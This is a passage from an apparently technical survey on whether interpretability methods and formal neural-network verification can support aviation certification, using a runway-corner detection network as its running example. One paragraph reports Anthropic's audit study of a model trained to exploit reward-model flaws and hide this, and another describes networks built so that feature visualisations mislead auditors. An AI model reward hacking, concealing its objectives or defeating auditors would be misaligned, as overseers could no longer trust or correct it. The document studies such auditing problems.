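Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f(x)$ is the output for the image, and $X$ comes from the baseline. Both methods are also linear. If a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

With a single pixel, completeness determines the score. In this example, the baseline is black (0), the pixel's brightness is 0.5, and the output is the horizontal position of a corner. The table gives outputs for four possible models. Each model's output follows straight lines between the listed points and continues in the same direction beyond 0.5.

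| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.25 | Output at 0.5 | Score | If the pixel gets slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Corner moves right |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Corner moves left |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Corner stays put |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Corner moves left |

A score of 2 doesn't distinguish A, B and C. An assessor would be wrong to read D's score of 0 as "this pixel doesn't matter."

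Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result under two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user asks about, as an all-black picture normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with straight-line pieces farther away, which holds for rectifier networks of reasonable size. Then every test that relies only on the scores satisfies

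$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance that it raises no false alarm in a model with a different behaviour. Each is calculated for the model of that kind on which the test does worst. No test based on the scores is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for both.

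A trained network may be better behaved than the worst model in its class, so they also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, varying one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range to see how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was about as good as guessing on images. The experiment treated single pixels as features, and an assessor would ask about whole regions, so the image result is less damaging than it sounds. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

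The gradient reliably shows only whether an output is sensitive to very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. To find out whether the artefact in the sky affects the output, an engineer can paint it out of 1,000 images and measure how far the predicted corners move, which is a better test than a saliency map.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, start from an explanation of one example and look for the largest region around it in which the explanation still predicts the model's output well enough. Their algorithm enlarges the region when sampled queries find no failures and shrinks it when they find one. If the explanation fails in a share $F$ of the region, $Q$ uniformly sampled queries miss every failure with probability at most $e^{-QF}$. For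 a share of one in a thousand, that is 37 per cent with 1,000 queries and 0.005 per cent with 10,000, but with 150,528 pixel values the share could be far smaller. The guarantee also covers only agreement between outputs, so a short decision tree could agree with the runway network throughout the region and still reach its answers in a completely different way.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

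Feature visualisation explains a unit rather than a single answer. An algorithm starts with a picture of random noise and adjusts it step by step to raise the unit's activation. The resulting picture is supposed to show what the unit detects. EASA includes this kind of method among its examples, so an applicant might well submit such pictures.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the pictures mislead. They took an image classifier with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They then added a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and combined the three, in effect, like this:

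$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \quad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is very large. For a photograph, $B$ is zero and the new unit $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During visualisation, $C$ is zero and the algorithm produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues repeated this across the last layer and could make the visualisations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

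In another network, they added filters that stay inactive on all natural images. These filters made all 512 units of a layer yield nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. Despite its faults, neuron coverage might expose this version, because images from the operating conditions would never activate the added filters.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that such fraud may rarely be plausible. They still conclude that feature visualisation is unreliable for an auditor who did not train the network, and a certification authority is such an auditor.

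These pictures can also mislead when nobody has altered the network. Geirhos and colleagues checked whether an unaltered classifier's picture for a class activates the same units as photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the "cat" picture were about as unlike those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. They also prove that, unless one already knows a great deal about a unit, knowing its highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them cannot guarantee a correct prediction of its activation on a new image, or even of whether that activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using these pictures to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

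### Changing activations and watching the output

Engineers can get more direct evidence by changing activations while the network runs. In ablation, they overwrite a component's activations, usually with zeros or with the component's average over many inputs, and check whether the output gets worse. Using zeros can give misleading results. If a unit normally varies between 4 and 6, later layers never received a zero from it in training, so the output may get worse because the value is unusual rather than because information is missing. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a warning about zero ablation for this reason.

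Activation patching uses activations from another input instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models. For the runway network it would go as follows:

1. Choose two images that differ in one respect, such as the same approach with the threshold bars visible and with the bars worn away.
2. Run the network on the first image and save its activations.
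3. Run it on the second image, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the reported corners move towards those of the first run.
5. Repeat this for every component of interest.

Copying from the intact image into the damaged one, called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Suppose component A responds to the bars, B responds to the runway's edges, and C places the corner, and the damage disturbs all three.

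| Structure | Components that noising finds | Components that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | A, B and C | C |
| C needs either A or B | C | A, B and C |

The second structure can hide unintended functions from an engineer who is looking for them. Suppose B responded to the artefact in the sky instead of the edges. Noising B would leave the corner in place as long as A worked, so the engineer might report that the network doesn't depend on the artefact. But at an airport with worn bars, the network would depend on it. Language models contain backups of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which researchers disabled one component and others made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

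Patching also reveals only the components that treat the two inputs differently. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the person, but misses any that make the answer a country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the choice of metric and of how to corrupt the input could lead to different interpretations of the same model.

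### The subspace illusion

Because a feature may be a direction rather than a whole component, researchers also patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

This replaces only the part of the activations $h_B$ along $v$ with the corresponding part of $h_A$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect even though the network doesn't normally use the direction.

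A layer with two units shows how this can happen. The first unit is 2 when the threshold bars are visible and −2 when they are not, but later layers ignore it. The second unit is 0 in both cases, although later layers would move the corner by one pixel per unit of its activation. The activations are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and copying the entire layer from one image to the other doesn't move the corner. Patching along $v$ = (0.71, 0.71), however, turns (−2, 0) into (0, 2), which moves the corner two pixels. An engineer might conclude that the network passes information about the bars along $v$, when the patch itself created the connection.

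Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Patching a direction that an optimiser had found in one layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer changed it by only 8 per cent, according to the summary in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

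Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could instead be described as holding two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out. They find it implausible that so many layers would contain such a pair, and call at least some of the directions illusions. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the effects can still be meaningful. Whether to call the directions illusions matters less for certification than for the science. A connection that ordinary images never activate doesn't explain how the network finds corners in those images, but it might still be a hazard if an unusual image could activate it.

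Checking for the illusion is hard. Limiting the size of the patch wouldn't help, since the patch in the example moves the activations by 2.8, less than the distance of 4 between the two images. Comparing the patch with a replacement of the whole layer exposes the illusion in this example but isn't decisive in general. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated by further experiments also had a larger effect than the whole-layer patch.

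### More than one circuit

Even sound interventions may not single out one explanation. If component C needs either A or B, then A and C together reproduce the behaviour, and so do B and C. Méloux and colleagues studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. In every case they found more than one. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

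Nobody can make such a list for larger networks. A layer of 50 units has about 10¹⁵ subsets, and testing a million of them per second would take 36 years. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a cleverer search could avoid this. It proves that many versions of the problem are intractable for ordinary feed-forward networks, and that many stay intractable even if an approximate answer will do. Some more modest questions can be answered efficiently. These are worst-case results, so a quick search might still succeed on a particular trained network, but the developer would have no general guarantee that it had succeeded.

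How much this matters depends on the developer's claim. The claim that a certain circuit is enough to find the corners can be true even if there are other circuits. But an assessor worried about unintended functions wants assurance that the network uses nothing else, and a single overlooked circuit makes that stronger claim false.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by planting the answer, as Fel and colleagues did with their collages. The best-known test of this kind on a language model is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered it using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests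 and searches of the training data, while the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not.

The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much they gained from examining the network's internals. It is still encouraging for certification, because an authority could ask an applicant for both.

Comparisons with simpler methods have been less favourable to sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 on an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on prompts unlike those in the training set, while probes that used the autoencoder's atoms did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in two language models and for steering the models' answers towards them.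 Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Methods such as taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept were best for detection, and prompting the model was best for steering.

These comparisons measure usefulness, and a faithful description may still be a poor tool for steering. They also concern concepts that somebody had already named. An unnamed cue, such as the artefact in the sky, needs a test closer to Anthropic's. A developer could train copies of the runway network on images in which a faint mark in the sky indicates where the corner is, then ask analysts who don't know about the mark to find out what is wrong. If they succeeded with all 20 copies, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, by the same calculation as for a clean set of test images. Cues that arise by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones.

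### What an assurance argument would need to record

EASA asks applicants to ensure that explanations are valid, but doesn't say how. Ward and Habli offer a structure for the missing argument. The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three claims support it: that the developer has chosen the right method, that the explanations reach the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, and that they have the right format. The claim about method has two parts, that the method provides the type of explanation the top claim calls for and that it is faithful enough. Each claim ends in a reference to evidence.

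Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and a second network turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same two steps, so Ward and Habli argue that the system's logic is transparent to clinicians even though nobody has interpreted either network. They call this explanation faithful by definition. It is faithful about the order of the steps, but it may not be faithful about how the second network uses the map. As with concept bottlenecks, that network might respond to details of the map that mean nothing to a clinician, and a faithful explanation would have to mention them.

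The table fills in the pattern for one claim about the runway network. It is an illustration and does not come from Ward and Habli.

| Claim | What the developer would record |
|---|---|
| Top claim | "Removing compression artefacts from the sky moves no corner by more than 0.1 pixels", with the network version and the operational design domain |
| Right type of method | Why painting out artefacts and patching activations can answer this question, and why a saliency map can't |
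| Faithful method | Results of randomisation and planted-cue tests on this network; choice of image pairs, metric and direction of patching; comparison with whole-layer patches |
| Right time and setting | Analysis before approval and again after retraining; weights, images and code available to the authority |
| Right audience | Assessors and accident investigators; pilots get a separate, shorter message |
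| Right format | Corner shifts in pixels for each band of distance and visibility, including the worst cases |

The record should include failed tests and abandoned methods, because a developer with several saliency methods and a free choice of baseline can usually find a map that highlights the runway. It should also state what remains unexplained, such as the share of a layer's activity that a dictionary leaves out, or the backup pathways that nobody has searched for. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of this kind of research.

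Safety researchers do not expect such a record to be enough for a safety argument on its own. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, built a safety argument for a system that advises on taking patients off mechanical ventilation. They used explanations to check that the predictions rested on valid clinical factors, and concluded that explanations are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, include mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, alongside families such as test results, formal methods and field data. They also write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal terms. On that view, a developer of a large model could offer little mechanistic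 evidence today. A developer of a smaller network with a narrow task could at least submit a specific claim about one cue, with the tests that might have refuted it.

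## Formal proof: guarantees with and without understanding the network

If a computer could prove that the runway network places every corner within two pixels for every image in its operational design domain, it would hardly matter how the network did it, and a developer might hope to skip interpretation. Formal proof would also catch some of the errors that traceability is meant to catch. In the landing-gear code, for example, the stray line switches the warning off above 250 knots. Even if no reviewer had noticed the missing tag, a program that searches for breaches of the requirement would find an aircraft at 251 knots with its gear up and no warning.

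Researchers can already prove properties like this for some networks, but not for the runway network, partly because of its size and partly because nobody can write its requirement in a form a computer can check.

### Searching for a counterexample

A verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and looks for an input that meets the first condition but produces an output that breaks the second. Any such input is a counterexample. If the verifier shows that none exists, the output condition holds for every permitted input, including those that were never tested.

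The verifier treats the network as a set of constraints. Each unit's sum is a linear equation in the previous layer's outputs, and standard algorithms solve linear constraints quickly. A rectifier (ReLU) isn't linear overall, but it is linear when it is on and when it is off, so the verifier can split the problem into those two cases and solve each. With $n$ rectifiers there may be $2^n$ cases, so verifiers avoid splitting where they can.

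They avoid many splits by working out the range of values each unit can take. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, use an example with two hidden units, whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1:

$$z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_2 - x_1, \quad y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$$

Suppose $y$ must never exceed 1.5. The sum $z_1$ lies between 0 and 3, and $z_2$ between −1 and 1. After the rectifiers, the ranges are 0 to 3 and 0 to 1. The output therefore lies between $2 \cdot 0 - 3 = -3$ and $2 \cdot 1 - 0 = 2$.

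These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. Reaching the upper bound of 2 would require the second unit to output 1 and the first to output 0 on the same input. This is impossible because the second unit outputs 1 only at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, while the first outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0.

The first unit needs no split, because its sum is never negative. Splitting the second unit gives two cases. If it is off, $y = -2x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 0. If it is on, $y = 2(x_2 - x_1) - (2x_1 + x_2) = x_2 - 4x_1$, which is at most 1. So $y$ never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds. If the limit had been 0.5, the search would have returned the counterexample (0, 1), where $y$ is 1.

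### Proofs about collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that Gopinath and colleagues later studied. A prototype replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give a wrong advisory in an encounter they did not simulate.

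Each network has six layers of 50 rectifiers, which gives up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex temporarily allows mismatches between a rectifier's input and output during the search, repairs them one at a time, and splits a rectifier into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the rectifiers, the bounds determined all the others. The table gives most of their results.

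| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proven for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proven for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proven for all | 11 hours |
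| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proven | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The 35 networks that sometimes ranked "clear of conflict" last turned out to be acceptable. They strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and whoever wrote the property hadn't allowed for this. The counterexample for "weak left" was more serious. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that engineers had also seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network.

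The time also depends on how large a set of inputs the proof covers. For one input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in any reading leave the advisory the same. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

### How far verifiers have come

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 tasks, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It runs on graphics processors and uses linear bounds, which track how units depend on shared inputs and so avoid some of the looseness of plain intervals. It splits cases only where these bounds are not enough. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks, but the organisers now allow an average of about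 two minutes per task.

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values, the same number as a runway image. Its 18 tasks involve changes to the image that range from altering a single pixel to altering every pixel slightly. Size alone therefore no longer rules out formal proof.

Attention is harder to verify than rectifiers because it multiplies activations by one another. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classify about 60 per cent of small photographs correctly. Its tasks let each colour value change by 1/255, a single step of brightness. One 384-by-384 matrix in the runway network has about twice as many weights as either benchmark network.

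Even the best tool can fail on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that classifies 85 per cent of its test images correctly. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved for only 60 per cent of the images that the answer was correct and stayed the same under changes of 2/255. It ran out of time on another 14 per cent.

### Who checks the verifier

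A certification authority would also have to trust the verifier. According to Ladner and colleagues, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool did so 94 times and the winner once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors, although a team of two produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding can also cause errors, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it prevented Reluplex from guaranteeing correct results.

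One remedy is to check each proof instead of the program that found it. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. For a proof, the verifier can record its tree of case splits and, for each final case, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. In the two-unit example with the second unit on, adding the bound $x_2 \le 1$ to four times the bound $-x_1 \le 0$ gives $x_2 - 4x_1 \le 1$, so $y$ can't exceed 1.5. The verifier needs to record only the multipliers 1 and 4, and a program much simpler than the verifier can check the sum.

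Desmartin and colleagues wrote such a checker using exact arithmetic and proved it correct. Their checker took more than four and a half times as long as the original verification and checking. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable record for every proof.

### Requirements that have no formula

Katz and colleagues could write their properties down because each input of ACAS Xu has its own meaning. For example, "the intruder is directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles. But there is no such formula over an image's 150,528 pixel values for "the image shows a runway three kilometres away in haze".

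Most proofs about images therefore start from a particular photograph and allow small changes to its pixels. Like any robustness proof, such a proof doesn't show that the network's answers are correct. It also covers very little of the operational design domain. Moving the camera by a metre, which a pilot would barely notice, may change thousands of pixels by far more than the proof allows.

In principle, a verifier can also check robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of the network whose inputs differ slightly. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks, because the second copy doubles the number of rectifiers and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region.

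A more promising approach puts a second network in front of the first to generate its input images. In one competition benchmark, a generator draws the camera view for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. An engineer can then state a property over positions and headings, and the verifier checks it for every picture the generator can draw. For the runway network, the true corners could be calculated from the aircraft's position, so even the two-pixel requirement could be written as a formula.

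However, the proof covers only the generator's pictures, not the camera's. If the generator never draws snow on the threshold, the proof doesn't apply to snow there. A verifier can't show that the pictures are realistic. The specifications by Mangal and colleagues, which compare concepts such as wheels and ears, have a similar weakness in their translation to CLIP.

Learned components that read sensors instead of images are better suited to proof. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from a series of measurements. The properties to check include monotonicity, which means that the estimate must move in only one direction as certain readings rise. A network that had learned a spurious pattern might well break this rule, and the company describes such checks as a way to show that a network has no unintended functions.

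### Proofs built on an explanation

Verifiers use a network's weights without interpreting them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a human explanation of a network could shorten a proof of its performance, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

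The models first give more attention to larger numbers, with each number getting on average about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. They then copy what they attend to. For the input 12, 49, 7, 50, a model gives 77 per cent of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so it outputs 50.

Each proof uses the weights to calculate a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. Where the explanation leaves something out, the calculation uses the worst value that part could have. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. This makes the method unusually attractive for certification, since an assessor doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the explanation is faithful.

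The table compares three of the 102 proof strategies. "Unexplained dimensions" are the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about the model's structure.

| Proof | Understanding it uses | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None; runs every input | about 10¹⁴ | about 10⁹ | 99.92% |
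| Cubic | The separate paths through the model; the order of the numbers hardly matters | about 3 × 10⁷ | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the input | about 2 × 10⁶ | about 8,000 | 70.2% |

Understanding a network shortens a proof by reducing the number of cases to check. For the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the more mixed inputs built from them. The number of inputs to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values (here 64) instead of its fourth power. For the sub-cubic proof, they grouped all numbers well below the largest and checked only the worst member of each group. Most of the parts of the proof they couldn't shorten involved mechanisms they didn't understand,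 such as exactly how the model copies a number.

The shorter proofs give looser bounds because the explanation is only approximately true. In one of the models' matrices, for example, a single pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next. Some proofs keep that pattern and assume the worst case for the rest. These proofs gave tighter bounds for models in which the pattern was more dominant, so a more faithful explanation improved the bound for the same amount of work.

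Understanding can also tighten a bound directly. When two terms depend on the same number, a crude proof takes the worst case of each separately, even if no single value of that number produces both. The interval bound of 2 in the two-unit network had the same flaw. Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation which terms hardly varied with one of their inputs, and rearranged the sums accordingly. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70 to 35 per cent.

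The remaining looseness is a serious problem. Even the cubic proof allows for errors on 4.7 per cent of inputs, nearly 60 times the real rate. Much of the difficulty comes from small leftovers that look like noise and have no known structure. Suppose 100 leftovers of size 0.01 are added together. Their sum is typically about 0.1 if their signs are random, but a proof must cover the worst case, which is 1. If each layer loosened the bound tenfold, it would be a million times too loose after six layers.

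Gross and colleagues found this problem within a single layer. When they simplified each of several matrices separately before multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the bound worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and they suggest guarantees for typical errors rather than worst-case ones. An authority would then have to accept an assumption about noise in place of a proof.

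*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which draws on the original paper and two follow-ups, presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. An accurate explanation gives a tight bound, and a simple one gives a short proof. Grading explanations may be the more realistic use of these proofs for now, because Gross and colleagues' models have one layer, no rectifiers and a task that can be programmed in one line of code.

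### Explanations that carry a guarantee

A proof can also support an explanation of a single answer. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, look for a set of pixels that is enough to fix the output. If the pixels in the set $A$ keep their values, then no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each of the other pixels can move the output by more than $\delta$:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for } i \notin A, \quad x'_i = x_i \ \text{for } i \in A \quad \Rightarrow \quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

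VeriX starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them one by one, beginning with those that seem to matter least. At each step, it uses a verifier to check whether the output stays within $\delta$ when this pixel and all those already released vary. If the verifier proves that it does, VeriX releases the pixel. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation, and the counterexample shows how changing it could alter the answer.

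On images of handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels and took about three minutes each, with $\varepsilon$ at 5 per cent of the brightness range. They often included black background, because a 2 might instead be a 0 or a 3 if certain background pixels were white. Wu and colleagues also found that explanations for a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line included both the painted lines and bare pavement where a line might have been.

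Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a popular method without guarantees. They kept the pixels that Anchors had selected and replaced the rest with parts of other images, up to 1,000 times per explanation. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits held up, and only 15 of 100 for traffic signs. The test shows that Anchors' explanations can be unreliable, but it isn't a fair comparison, because VeriX's guarantees don't cover such large changes. For traffic signs, they covered changes of only half a per cent.

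The choice of $\varepsilon$ largely determines the explanation. For one handwritten 0, the explanation was empty when $\varepsilon$ was 1 per cent, because no change that small could alter the answer. The order of the pixels also matters, and when VeriX went through them at random, the explanations for digits grew from 181 to 294 pixels on average. An assessor should therefore read a VeriX explanation as one of many sufficient sets of pixels, not as an account of how the network uses them.

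The method is also slow. For a convolutional version of the taxiing network, one explanation of a 27-by-54-pixel image took almost two and a half hours, or about six seconds per pixel. At that pace, a 224-by-224 runway image would take three and a half days, and each check would probably take much longer because the network would be much larger. A faster but less thorough verifier can help. If it fails to prove that a pixel is safe to release, the pixel stays in the explanation, making it larger than necessary but still correct. VeriX+, a successor described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), produces smaller explanations in less time.

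### Proofs in a certification file

The statements in this table are illustrations for the runway network, and nobody has proven any of them.

| Kind of proof | What the file could state | What the developer would still have to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, small changes to images | "In these 1,000 images, changing the sky by up to 2 per cent moves no corner by more than 0.1 pixels" | That the images represent the operational design domain and that real disturbances are this small |
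| Verifier with a generator | "Every corner is within two pixels in every picture the generator draws from one to six kilometres" | That the generator draws everything the camera may see |
| Compact proof | "All four corners are within two pixels in at least 99 per cent of images from this distribution" | That images in service follow the distribution |
| Guaranteed explanation | "In this image, if these 4,000 pixels stay fixed, changes of up to 2 per cent elsewhere move no corner by more than 0.1 pixels" | That the limit of 2 per cent is meaningful and that the image is typical |

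A verifier's proof would fit most easily into existing practice, because it does the job of a test but covers a whole region of inputs instead of one. It needs no interpretation of the network, but somebody has to choose the property to prove. An engineer who suspects compression artefacts in the sky can have the verifier check the sky, but one who hasn't thought of them gets no warning.

A guaranteed explanation could provide such a warning. If VeriX kept a patch of sky in its explanation of a corner, the engineer would have a reason to look there. Applicants could also submit the explanation for EXP-17, EASA's objective on the validity of explanations. It would be valid only in a narrow sense, because the proof shows that the pixels are sufficient within the stated limits but doesn't show how the network uses them.

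Compact proofs test an account of the mechanism, but they would need to scale from one layer to a full vision network while losing much less accuracy. A smaller step would be to use partial understanding of the network to help an ordinary verifier, as Gopinath and colleagues did for ACAS Xu by splitting a proof in two at a hidden layer.

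## A runway-landing network examined and monitored from the inside

Valentin and colleagues trained a working runway network and present what they found inside it as evidence for certification. They think fully explaining such a network is not yet possible, so they propose a minimum condition. The network must separate two kinds of feature, which they call content and style, and its answers must depend mostly on content. Content includes runway edges, threshold markings and the horizon. Style includes haze, lighting and the colours of a particular simulator. A network can use style to lower its training loss, but it may then fail on images that look different.

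### The network and its images

The images come from LARD v2, an open dataset. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026, *LARD 2.0*) chose camera positions on the approaches to 260 large airports and rendered views from them in five programs, including Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and the flight simulator X-Plane, so many runways appear from the same position in several visual styles. About 110,000 images remained after they discarded faulty ones. Valentin's team used images from four of the five programs, leaving out Microsoft's Flight Simulator.

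The network takes crops of 224 by 224 pixels. The team drew random crops until one contained the whole runway, a procedure that stands in for an earlier stage that finds the runway. About 64 per cent of the images come from airports with parallel runways, where the image alone doesn't show which runway the network should locate. The team therefore painted a small square in the top-left corner of the crop, coloured red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre.

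The last stage, which averages the patch centres $c_p$ by score, is very simple. For corner $k$ it has one list of weights $w_k$, which gives a patch with activations $z_p$ the score $w_k \cdot z_p$. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{pk} = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot z_p}}{\sum_q e^{\,w_k \cdot z_q}}, \qquad \text{corner}_k = \sum_p \alpha_{pk}\, c_p$$

This stage has only 1,536 weights. Valentin and colleagues kept it small so that little computation could be hidden there and the patch activations would have to contain nearly everything the network had computed.

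One version of the network started from DINOv2's existing weights, and another started from random weights and trained for twice as long. The table gives the corner errors in pixels.

| Network | Training images, mean | Test images, mean | Test images, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Trained from scratch | 1.7 | 7.4 | 3.2 |

They consider a median error of 1.9 pixels typically acceptable for calculating the aircraft's pose, and they attribute the much higher mean to runways that are heavily hidden or partly out of the frame. But half the test images have an average corner error of at least 1.9 pixels, so the network is far from placing every corner within two pixels.

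### Sorting atoms into content and style

To find features, the team applied the dictionary-learning method K-SVD to the patch activations. It learned 512 atoms, with at most eight active in any patch. Background patches outnumber useful ones by almost a hundred to one, so the team fitted the dictionary mainly to the four patches per image that most influenced the corners. The dictionary explains over 90 per cent of the variance in activations from such patches. The team then used the same atoms to describe all 12 million patches in the test set, but the 90 per cent figure doesn't cover the background patches, which make up most of that set.

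The dictionary was also built from the test images. This probably does little harm in a research paper, since K-SVD uses no labels, but a developer who wanted credit for the analysis would have to repeat it on images not used to build the dictionary.

The next step is to decide which atoms are content. Let $p_j^s$ be the share of patches from image source $s$ in which atom $j$ is active. The team calculated how much this share varies between the four sources, relative to its average:

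$$\mathrm{CV}_j = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } p_j^s \text{ over } s}{\text{mean of } p_j^s \text{ over } s}$$

An atom active in 4, 5, 5 and 6 per cent of patches from the four sources has a value of 0.14. One active in 12, 2, 3 and 3 per cent has the same average but a value of 0.81. The team reasoned that a feature found equally often in all four sources probably belongs to the scene, while one concentrated in a single source probably comes from how that source draws the scene. They labelled atoms with values below the median "contentful" and the rest "stylistic".

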